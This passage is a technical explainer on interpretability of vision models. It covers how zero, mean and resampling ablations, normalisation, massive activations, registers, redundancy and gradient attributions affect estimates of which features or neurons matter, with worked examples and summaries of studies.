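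The result also depends on what replaces the activation. If the researcher sets a feature to its average m instead of zero, the score changes by (zⱼ − m)(w · dⱼ). On the apple pie photograph in the first section, "indoor light" had an activation of 7 and an average of 5, and "pie" had an activation of 6 and an average of 2. If their alignments are equal, "indoor light" is slightly more important when each is set to zero (7 to 6), but "pie" is twice as important when each is set to its average (4 to 2). Setting a feature to zero measures everything it adds to the score, while setting it to its average measures only how much its contribution on this photograph differs from its average contribution.

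### Normalisation and saturation

Vision transformers normalise each token's vector before most computations, which roughly means dividing it by its length. Suppose a vector has a component of 3 along the pie direction and a component of 4 along a perpendicular one. Its length is 5, so after normalisation the pie component is 0.6. Removing the perpendicular feature leaves a vector of length 3, so the normalised pie component rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the linear formula predicts that the perpendicular feature has no effect on it.

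Normalisation also weakens comparisons of one feature across images. If all of a token's activations double, the normalised vector stays the same. An activation of 6 in a vector of length 60 is the same size after normalisation as an activation of 60 in a vector of length 600.

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) derives the side effect for an attention head whose output passes through a normalisation step and a small network in the same block. Removing the head changes what the small network adds, even though that network is unedited. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the linear model predicted the edited network less accurately when this side effect was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 combinations of removed parts.

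An output is saturated when it has nearly reached its limit and hardly responds to further change. Suppose a model chooses between "pie" and "tart", and a feature adds 3 to the lead of "pie" in class score. If the lead is 8, removing the feature reduces the probability of "pie" from 99.97 to 99.3 per cent. If the lead is 2, the same removal reduces it from 88 to 27 per cent, although the feature's activation and alignment are the same in both cases. A researcher who measures class scores instead of probabilities avoids this problem, but the layers between the feature and the scores can saturate too.

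### Massive activations and register tokens

A few activations in transformers are far larger than all the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median in the same layer. These are single entries in a token's vector, not autoencoder features. In the "Large" versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, they found fewer than four on an example image, and they found none in MAE, another vision transformer. The massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2 occur at fixed positions in the vector but on varying patches.

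In the language model LLaMA2-7B, zeroing just four of these very large activations reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 per cent, while zeroing four activations of median size had no effect. But when Sun and colleagues set the four large activations to their average values instead, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. In CLIP's image encoder, zeroing the two largest activations also clearly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

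Massive activations thus work like a bias, a constant that later layers depend on. Their size correctly indicates that removing them will harm the model, but it does not help explain why the model answered "pie" rather than "dog", because they are about equally large on both photographs.

Massive activations have their effect through attention, in which each token compares its query vector with the key vectors of all tokens and takes the most information from the best matches. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) explains that a token with a massive activation has a key that scores highly against any query, so other tokens attend to it regardless of what it shows.

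In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) had described a related phenomenon in the lengths of whole token vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.4 per cent of patch tokens had a length above 150, while most had lengths between 0 and 100. The long ones lay mainly in uniform background. A linear classifier could recover a token's position in the image 42 per cent of the time from an ordinary token and 23 per cent from a long one. Accuracy in recognising types of aircraft was 17 per cent from an ordinary patch token and 79 per cent from a long one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

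Registers are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. When models were trained with a few of them, the patch tokens with large norms disappeared, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Sun and colleagues doubt that registers matter as a store of image information. When they replaced every register's vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in four sizes of DINOv2. Yet Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, could identify the class of an ImageNet picture from a single register of the "Large" model with 83 per cent accuracy. Both results can hold because the registers contain information about the image that the model's own classification hardly depends on. That information might still matter for tasks that Sun and colleagues did not test,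 such as outlining objects.

Jiang and colleagues also found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer seem to create the long tokens in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced performance on ImageNet by about 20 per cent, while moving their activity to an extra blank token left accuracy at 71.3 per cent. A labeller that saw only the most active patches of such a neuron would probably call it "plain background". That label might predict the neuron's firing quite well, but it would leave out the neuron's role in attention.

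Long tokens also occur in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had thought that only large models had them in DINOv2. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in small versions of other models. They also found patches that attract a lot of attention without having long vectors, so an attention map is not a reliable way to spot long tokens.

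### Massive activations in sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder's training loss squares the errors, so long tokens have a large effect on it. If 4 of 196 patch tokens are ten times as long as the others, they account for about two thirds of the total squared length.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, reported how this affects feature rankings in language models. They trained several TopK autoencoders on each model, changing only the random seed. They ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when each was set to zero, then checked whether the top 50 had counterparts in the other runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. In seven of the ten language models, the highest-ranked features were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole.

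In the worst affected models, massive activations put over 90 per cent of the variance along a single direction, and a TopK autoencoder can rebuild the signal along that direction in many ways. If the signal has size 10, one feature pointing along the direction can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two features can also rebuild it if they point 80 degrees away from the direction, on opposite sides. Their sideways parts cancel, and each needs an activation of 28.8.

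TopK doesn't penalise activation size, so it doesn't favour the single feature over the pair. If a researcher removes one of the pair, the two no longer cancel and the reconstruction is off by 28.8, almost three times the signal. Removing both leaves an error of only 10. Each feature in the pair has a large activation and a large effect when removed, although the pair is only one of many ways to rebuild the signal.

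An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because its total activation is 10 instead of 57.6. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred in other runs rose from 6 to 95 per cent. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also made the top features much more reproducible. Replacing active values with zero causes part of the problem. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each one with another typical active value of the same feature, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top features recurred, but only 27.5 per cent of Pythia-1.4B's did.

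Delisle and Tan tested the importance rankings only in language models. For vision, they measured reconstruction in DINOv2, where a single direction held 96 per cent of the variance in the patch tokens. The autoencoder left 1.3 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 34 per cent of the variance outside that direction. In a version trained with registers, the main direction held only 4 per cent of the variance, and the two unexplained shares were nearly equal. At least one vision transformer therefore meets the conditions for unreliable rankings, but we don't yet know whether its most important features also fail to recur.

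### Redundancy and removals without effect

Two features can do the same job, so neither seems to matter when only one is removed. Suppose a later neuron computes min(1, A + B), where A is a crust feature and B is a filling feature. On a photograph of a pie, both features are 1 and the neuron's output is 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. On a photograph without a pie, both features are 0, and switching on A alone raises the output from 0 to 1. The crust feature is therefore part of how the model detects pies, even though removing it alone from the pie photograph has no effect.

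Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express this as a sum. They study activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, and show that

effect of removal = effect of insertion + interaction

Removal means running the pie photograph with A's value from the other photograph, and insertion means running the other photograph with A's value from the pie photograph. For the crust feature, the sum is 0 = 1 + (−1). The interaction measures how much A's effect depends on the rest of the model. It is zero if the later layers are linear, apart from a constant, over the range of the change. Otherwise, it can grow with the size of the change and with how sharply the later layers curve.

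The main examples are attention heads in language models. GPT-2 has backup heads that help work out which person a sentence refers to. These score low when removed alone, because other heads do the same work, but they take over when those heads are gone. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, while removing only 26 of them reduced it by about 4.7. We therefore cannot predict the effect of removing several heads together by simply adding up the effects of removing each one alone.

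Conversely, insertion can miss features that removal detects. If the later neuron computes max(0, A + B − 1), it activates only when both features are present. Removing either from the pie photograph reduces the output from 1 to 0, but inserting either alone into the other photograph does not change the output.

Even when the readout is fully linear, a researcher who records only the model's answer can miss a feature's effect. Khemais gives a construction in which two features each contribute −0.5 to a score of −1, and a negative score means "no". Removing one feature raises the score to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching, which replaces that feature's contribution with its value of 1 on a second input, raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Removal measures the size of the feature's contribution on the first input (0.5), while patching measures the difference between its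 contributions on the two inputs (1.5), and neither number limits the other.

If removing a feature has no effect, the feature may be unused, other features may be compensating for its loss, or the output may be saturated. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can remove the feature together with its likely substitutes, insert it into an image where those substitutes are inactive, or measure the change in the model's score instead of its answer. The strongest evidence that a unit is unused on a task is that no path connects it to the output. For example, when a transformer classifies from the class token alone, the patch tokens after the last block cannot affect the result.

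## Experiments that remove units

In an ablation, a researcher replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the image. Later layers still use the replacement value, so the result depends on which value the researcher chose as well as on the unit.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling replaces it with the unit's activation on another image, chosen at random. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that, in language models, mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the dataset.

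Suppose a unit's activation is 8 on half of the images and 12 on the rest, and the next layer adds it to a class score. On an image where it is 12, zero ablation lowers the score by 12 and mean ablation lowers it by 2. Resampling lowers it by either 4 or 0, an average of 2. Mean ablation and resampling can give different results if the next layer is nonlinear. If it computes max(0, h − 10) from the activation h, mean ablation lowers its output from 2 to 0, while resampling lowers it by only 1 on average. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes mean ablation as inserting the average activation, and resampling as averaging the effects of different activations.

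*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing a unit's activation can harm the model's answer. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing gives them false information, which may also conflict with what the other units provide. If a researcher resamples a pie feature on a photograph of a dog and draws an activation of 6, the later layers receive evidence of both a pie and a dog. Any resulting harm does not show that the feature was useful on that photograph.

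Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes the same information, so Li and Janson argue that the least harmful constant gives the best measure of the component's importance. They find this constant by gradient descent and call the method optimal ablation. They tested it on attention heads and other large components of GPT-2, in a task where the model must identify which person a sentence refers to. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 33 per cent of the harm caused by mean ablation, 18 per cent of that caused by resampling and 11 per cent of that caused by zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement values.

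These proportions do not hold for every unit in a vision model. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the attention neurons of a "Base" vision transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3 to 48.7 per cent with either zero or mean ablation. It fell further, to 39.3 per cent, when the replacement activations came from images of random pixels. Pochinkov and colleagues note that most attention neurons have activations spread evenly around zero, so zero and the mean are nearly the same.

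Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting channels to their mean activation did more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. This may be because these channels end in a ReLU and are often at zero anyway, whereas the mean adds a weak signal for every image.

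### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos and colleagues started a dispute about whether units that respond to a single class matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on pies and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that fires for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

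They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's loss rose on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

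Other results from the same study suggested that selectivity may be a weakness. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, those that classified new images best also lost the least accuracy when units were removed. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, made networks more robust to removals and their channels less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that excite a unit most, "may be misleading".

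Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy obscures the damage to individual classes. They removed channels one at a time and measured accuracy separately for each class. When they removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet that recognises places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

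For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The more selective the channel, the more its removal tended to hurt the worst-hit class. Removing selective channels still reduced overall accuracy less, so the results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues, and the two studies differ mainly in how they define importance.

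With so many classes, removing almost anything might hurt one of them badly, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of channels. The worst-hit classes then lost less accuracy. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on channels from three AlexNets to predict which class each channel mattered to most. The classifier was right for 39 per cent of the channels in two other AlexNets when it received each channel's overlap with the concepts of Network Dissection, and for 38 per cent when it received the channel's selectivity for each class instead. A channel's label or activations can therefore help identify the class it affects most, even though neither predicts its effect on overall accuracy.

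However, a unit's selectivity may be only weakly related to how much removing it harms accuracy on a single class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about −0.22 between selectivity and the change in accuracy for the worst-hit class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Removing one unit at a time can also miss the importance of units that perform the same function. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when Amjad and colleagues removed several units together.

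*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises the separate objection that removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. They found that the networks did not need selective units, and that learning them sometimes made performance worse. This is compatible with the bed experiment, because a network that has learned a bed channel may depend on it to recognise bedrooms even if another network could recognise them without one.

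### Removing the units that matter most to a class

If a few units support each class, removing them together should stop the network from recognising that class without affecting the others. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 convolutional network that classifies scenes. They set channels to zero one at a time and ranked them by how much this hurt recognition of one class on training images. They then removed groups of channels and measured the effect on separate validation images.

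The table shows the results for "ski resort". The middle column gives the accuracy in telling ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Channels removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 channels left it hardly able to recognise ski resorts but barely changed its overall accuracy. With only those 20 channels, it recognised ski resorts almost as well as before and almost nothing else. On average across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0 per cent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

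The four most important channels for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, so their labels seem informative. Bau and colleagues selected the channels by measuring the effect of removing them, so the experiment doesn't show that a ranking by activation size would have found the same 20. They also found that channels among the four most important for many classes matched their labels better than channels that were important for one class or none.

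In a second experiment, they selected units by label alone. They used an image generator trained on photographs of churches and removed the 20 units whose active regions best matched trees. The area covered by trees in 10,000 generated images fell by 53 per cent. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had been. Labels may predict the effects of removing units better in a generator than in a classifier, because a generator's units help to produce the picture.

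### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

Most labelling methods look at a unit's top-activating images, so it matters how much of the unit's effect occurs on them. Oikarinen and Weng measured this by setting every channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and running the ImageNet validation images through the model. For each channel and image, they calculated an impact:

impact = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

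An image scores 1 if the model classifies it correctly only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without the channel, and 0 otherwise. ΔAcc is this score divided by the number of images that the full model classifies correctly. ΔL is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the full model's total loss. The impact is positive if the channel helps on that image.

Suppose the full model classifies eight of ten images correctly, with a total loss of 5. Removing a channel makes one of the eight correct answers wrong and raises the loss on that image from 0.5 to 1. ΔAcc is then 1/8, or 0.125, and ΔL is −0.5/5, or −0.1, so the impact is 0.1125.

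The researchers sorted the images by the channel's average activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the highest fraction β:

Top Impact(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

The absolute value bars mean that harmful impacts count as much as helpful ones. If impact were unrelated to activation, the tenth of the images with the highest activations would account for a tenth of the total impact. The table gives averages over the channels in each part of the network.

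| Images with the highest activation | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.084% | 0.110% | 0.268% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 0.454% | 0.574% | 1.369% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 3.526% | 4.160% | 8.654% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 14.80% | 16.53% | 28.28% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
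| Top 50% | 55.23% | 59.49% | 62.08% | 76.85% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Strong activations matter more than average ones. The top 15 images account for 0.258 per cent of the impact, nearly nine times the 0.03 per cent they would have if every image contributed equally. The top tenth of images accounts for about three times its equal share. The effect is strongest in the last stage and almost absent in the first layer.

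But most of a channel's impact comes from its weaker activations. MILAN describes a neuron from its top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect with soft-WPMI uses about 100, which together account for only 1.522 per cent of the impact. The top tenth of activations accounts for less than a third.

Top Impact compares images within one unit and doesn't rank units. Each channel's shares add up to 100 per cent, whatever its total effect. A channel whose removal changes 1,000 answers and one whose removal changes ten could both have 31 per cent of their impact on the top tenth of images. The table therefore doesn't show whether the channel with the larger activation matters more.

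The shares may also depend on zero ablation. For example, a channel might have an activation of 7 on a tenth of the images and 5 on the rest, and an effect proportional to the change in its activation. With zero ablation, the top tenth accounts for 13 per cent of the total effect. Mean ablation replaces each activation with the mean, 5.2, which changes it by 1.8 on the top tenth and by 0.2 on the others, so the top tenth accounts for 50 per cent. Some of the impact that Oikarinen and Weng found outside the top images could therefore come from removing a constant part of the activation. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much.

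### Blurring aircraft parts and suppressing features

A region of an image can matter a great deal to a classifier even if the feature that fires there does not. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested regions and features separately in a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that classifies photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last 7 by 7 grid of activations and picked eight features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and windows.

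For each feature, Sharma used the 50 patches that activated it most. In one test, Sharma blurred the patch, or a 3 by 3 block of patches around it, and compared the result with blurring a random part of the same image. In the other, Sharma kept the image unblurred and set the feature to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions, with a randomly chosen feature as the control. The table shows averages over the eight features.

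| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Random control | Answers changed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 by 3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Zero the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring a block around the feature's location lowered the score about 46 times as much as removing the feature everywhere. The blur affects everything the network computes from that region, including hundreds of other features, so its effect can't be attributed only to the feature used to choose the region. Removing the feature from a single position had a tiny effect partly because the classifier averages the 49 positions, so the removal changes the average by only a forty-ninth of the feature's activation there.

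Sharma suggests that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over many features. That seems likely, because only the pooling and classifier layers come after these features, so other features can do little to compensate when one is missing. Each feature probably supplies only a small part of the score.

The control for the feature test is weak. In a sparse autoencoder, a randomly chosen feature is usually inactive, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A better control would be another feature with a similar activation on the same image. However, the effect of 0.098 isn't due to the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, because Sharma measured all the feature effects against an unaltered reconstruction.

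In the published figures for the eight features, activation size is a poor predictor of importance. The feature with the highest average activation over its top 50 patches responds to airliner windows, and removing it everywhere lowered the score by 0.074. A feature for the wing and engine area of the Boeing 747 had a lower activation, but removing it lowered the score by 0.237. Across all eight, the rank correlation between average activation and effect is about 0.24. Eight hand-picked features are too few to establish a general relation.

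Removing features in groups can have a clearer effect. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a linear classifier that uses the features of an autoencoder trained on a video model as input. Setting the 50 features with the largest classifier weights to zero reduced accuracy from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent, while removing 50 random features gave 19.2. Removing the top 100 reduced accuracy less than removing the top 50, because some features support the right answer and others count against it. These are effects on the added classifier, which may use the features differently from the video model.

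### Selectivity and causal impact in CLIP

The master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) scored ten neurons from the last convolutional block of a CLIP image encoder separately on selectivity and causal impact. The neurons responded to concepts such as fire, sailboats and Arabic script. The selectivity score compares a neuron's activations on images of its concept with its activations on other images, and reaches 1 when the two sets do not overlap.

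To measure causal impact, Bocini set the neuron to zero, then doubled its activation, and recorded how far each change moved CLIP's output vector:

impact = ½ (‖E₀ − E‖ / ‖E‖ + ‖E₂ − E‖ / ‖E‖)

E is the normal output vector, E₀ is the output with the neuron at zero, and E₂ is the output with its activation doubled. Bocini computes the impact as an average over images of the neuron's concept, usually 30 of them, and then rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

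All ten neurons had a selectivity of 0.999 or 1.000, but their impact scores ranged from 0.084 for the mushroom neuron to 0.310 for the fashion model neuron. So neurons that separate their concept almost perfectly can differ nearly fourfold in their effect on the output. The commentary on the results describes the Arabic script neuron as having no causal effect, but its impact score was 0.207, the fourth highest.

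The correlation between selectivity and impact was 0.106. This is weak evidence about neurons in general, because Bocini chose only highly selective ones, so their selectivity varied too little to predict much. The impact score measures how far the output moves but not in which direction, so a high score for the fashion model neuron doesn't show that the neuron makes CLIP's output more like the text "fashion model".

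### Why zero ablation overstates the role of registers

Experiments on vision transformers with registers show how much a result can depend on the replacement value. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied small versions of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, each with four registers. They tested four ways of replacing the registers after every block. The table shows ImageNet classification accuracy and a score for how well the patch tokens could be used to outline objects.

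| Registers replaced with | DINOv2, classes | DINOv3, classes | DINOv2, outlines | DINOv3, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 67.3 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Their average over many images | 67.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

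Setting the registers to zero lowers DINOv3's classification performance by 36.6 points, but the other three replacements leave performance within about a point of normal. The models need vectors that look like registers in those positions, but for these tasks they hardly need the registers of the image they are processing. Zero ablation alone therefore exaggerates how much they depend on that image's registers. The larger "Base" versions showed the same pattern. Sun and colleagues had similarly found that replacing DINOv2's registers with their averages barely changed its accuracy.

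Zeros do so much damage because they are far from any value a register normally takes, and other tokens attend to registers a lot. In the last layer of DINOv3, the class token directs 29 per cent of its attention to them. Parodi and colleagues measured how much each replacement changed the attention patterns in that layer, on a scale where 0 means no change. The score was 0.177 for zeros and 0.001 for averages. The disturbance from zeros also grew from layer to layer.

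Two controls help rule out other explanations. Setting four random patch tokens to zero lowered the small models' classification accuracy by at most about a point, so the harm from zeroing depends on which tokens are zeroed. Replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent, the same as setting it to zero and no better than guessing. Mean ablation can therefore still detect a token whose information about the image matters.

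Parodi and colleagues recommend running either mean replacement or shuffling between images alongside zero ablation. Their tests kept the models' weights fixed, so registers might matter more after further training for a new task. They also replaced the registers in all layers at once, which could hide a dependence on particular layers.

The same problem should be smaller for most sparse autoencoder features, because they are zero on most images and later layers usually receive that value. It is more likely to affect features that are active on nearly every image, such as the "indoor light" feature in the first section. Setting that feature to zero would show what happens when a usually present signal disappears. Giving it the activation from another photograph would test whether the model's output depends on how the light differs between the two images.

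## Measuring contributions with gradients

Removing 2,048 channels one at a time on 50,000 images takes more than 100 million runs of the model. Gradients give an estimate of how much each unit in a layer contributes to a chosen output, such as the score for "pie", using one forward and one backward pass per image. The estimate is positive if the unit raises the output and negative if it lowers it.

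### Activation times gradient

The gradient of an output y with respect to a unit's activation h is the rate at which y changes when h changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the distance between h and a baseline value h₀ gives the simplest estimate:

contribution = (h − h₀) × ∂y/∂h

The baseline is usually zero, so the contribution estimates how far the output would fall if the unit were set to zero. The estimate is exact if the rest of the network is linear, because the gradient is constant and equals the unit's alignment with the output. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the gradient is the dot product of the feature's decoder direction and the output's gradient with respect to the layer's activations, so one backward pass is enough to compute the gradients for every feature in the dictionary.

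CLIP's output is a cosine similarity, which is not linear in the activations. *From What to How* derives the contribution of a feature in the final class token. Apart from a factor that grows with the feature's activation, it is approximately:

cos(v, t) − y cos(v, x)

Here v is the decoder direction after CLIP's last projection, t is the text's vector, x is the image's vector, and y is the cosine similarity of t and x. The first term is the feature's alignment with the text. The second term corrects for the feature's alignment with the image, because a feature that points the same way as the image vector mostly lengthens it, which doesn't change the cosine. Suppose y is 0.3 and a feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the text and 0.8 with the image. Its contribution is proportional to 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, so it lowers the similarity even though it points towards the text.

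The researchers checked the estimates on ImageNet by setting features to zero, starting with the largest contribution, and averaging the similarity score over the removals. A lower average means a better ranking. The average was about 17 per cent, compared with 20 when they ordered the features by alignment alone and over 25 with a random order. Alignment alone does worse because it ignores how active the feature is on the image. The paper also suggests using activation alone as a substitute when there is no particular output to explain, but activation can't show whether a feature raises or lowers a score.

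### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only what happens close to the current activation. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) applied to pixels, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. For a hidden unit, the program fades the image in over several steps and computes:

contribution = Σₖ (∂y/∂h at step k) × (h at step k − h at step k−1)

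*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives simple examples in which the two methods disagree. The table shows two cases like these, each with a single unit, a baseline of zero and many small steps.

| Output y | Activation h | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Effect of setting h to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(h, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(h − 1, 0) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

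In the first row, the output is saturated, so the gradient is zero. In the second, the unit's activation is just above the threshold where it starts to affect the output, but activation times gradient counts the whole activation.

Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, which means the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline. This holds only if every path from the image to the output runs through that layer.

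Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how it is divided among the features. In the earlier example of redundancy, a neuron computes min(1, A + B) from a crust feature A and a filling feature B, which are both 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature a contribution of 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect. If the neuron instead needs both features and computes max(0, A + B − 1), each still gets 0.5, but removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. Activation times gradient gives each feature 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. These values match the effect of removing one feature, but they add up to 0 and 2, while the output is 1 in both cases.

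### Comparing the estimates with removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the hidden-unit version of integrated gradients and called it conductance. Their formula was slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that it is equivalent to the sum over steps given above, which standard software can calculate.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they removed the ten channels with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. They repeated this with the top ten channels by other measures. In a separate test, they selected channels by their importance to whole classes and trained small classifiers on them to distinguish five classes, where guessing would give 20 per cent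 accuracy. The accuracies in the table are totals over four sets of classes.

| Measure | Correlation with effect of removal | Accuracy, 5 channels | Accuracy, 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Activation size was almost unrelated to the effect of removal. This may be partly because the channels came from several layers, whose activations have different scales, and because the test covered only the ten most active channels per image. Activation times gradient did best on the removal test, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing one channel at a time favours it, for the reason shown in the redundancy example above.

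Activation still matters as one factor in the product. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels was enough to change the network's answer. Removing the top ten channels ranked by average gradient, which leaves out the activation, changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images.

Integrated gradients takes more computation than activation times gradient but isn't always more accurate. Shrikumar and colleagues compared the two in a digit classifier. Within a layer, they removed the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' estimated contributions. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for integrated gradients and 255.3 for activation times gradient. A third method, DeepLIFT, which uses special rules for nonlinear steps, had an average error of 145.7.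 They caution that activation times gradient would do worse where outputs saturate.

Gradients can also be better than activations for predicting whether a feature increases or decreases a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared gradients with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a behaviour from activations. They used text prompts and four combinations of a model and a sparse autoencoder. Among features whose removal had some effect, gradients predicted the direction of that effect correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while the probes did so in 17 to 35 per cent, which is worse than chance. Features selected by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation with the behaviour. Whether the gap is as large in vision models has not been tested.

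### Images where a unit is most relevant

A unit's contribution varies from image to image, so a researcher can illustrate the unit with the images where it contributes most instead of those where it is most active. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues call this relevance maximisation in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). They calculate contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and passes a quantity called relevance backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 6 and 2. Concept relevance propagation follows only the relevance that passes through chosen channels, which produces a separate heatmap for each channel.

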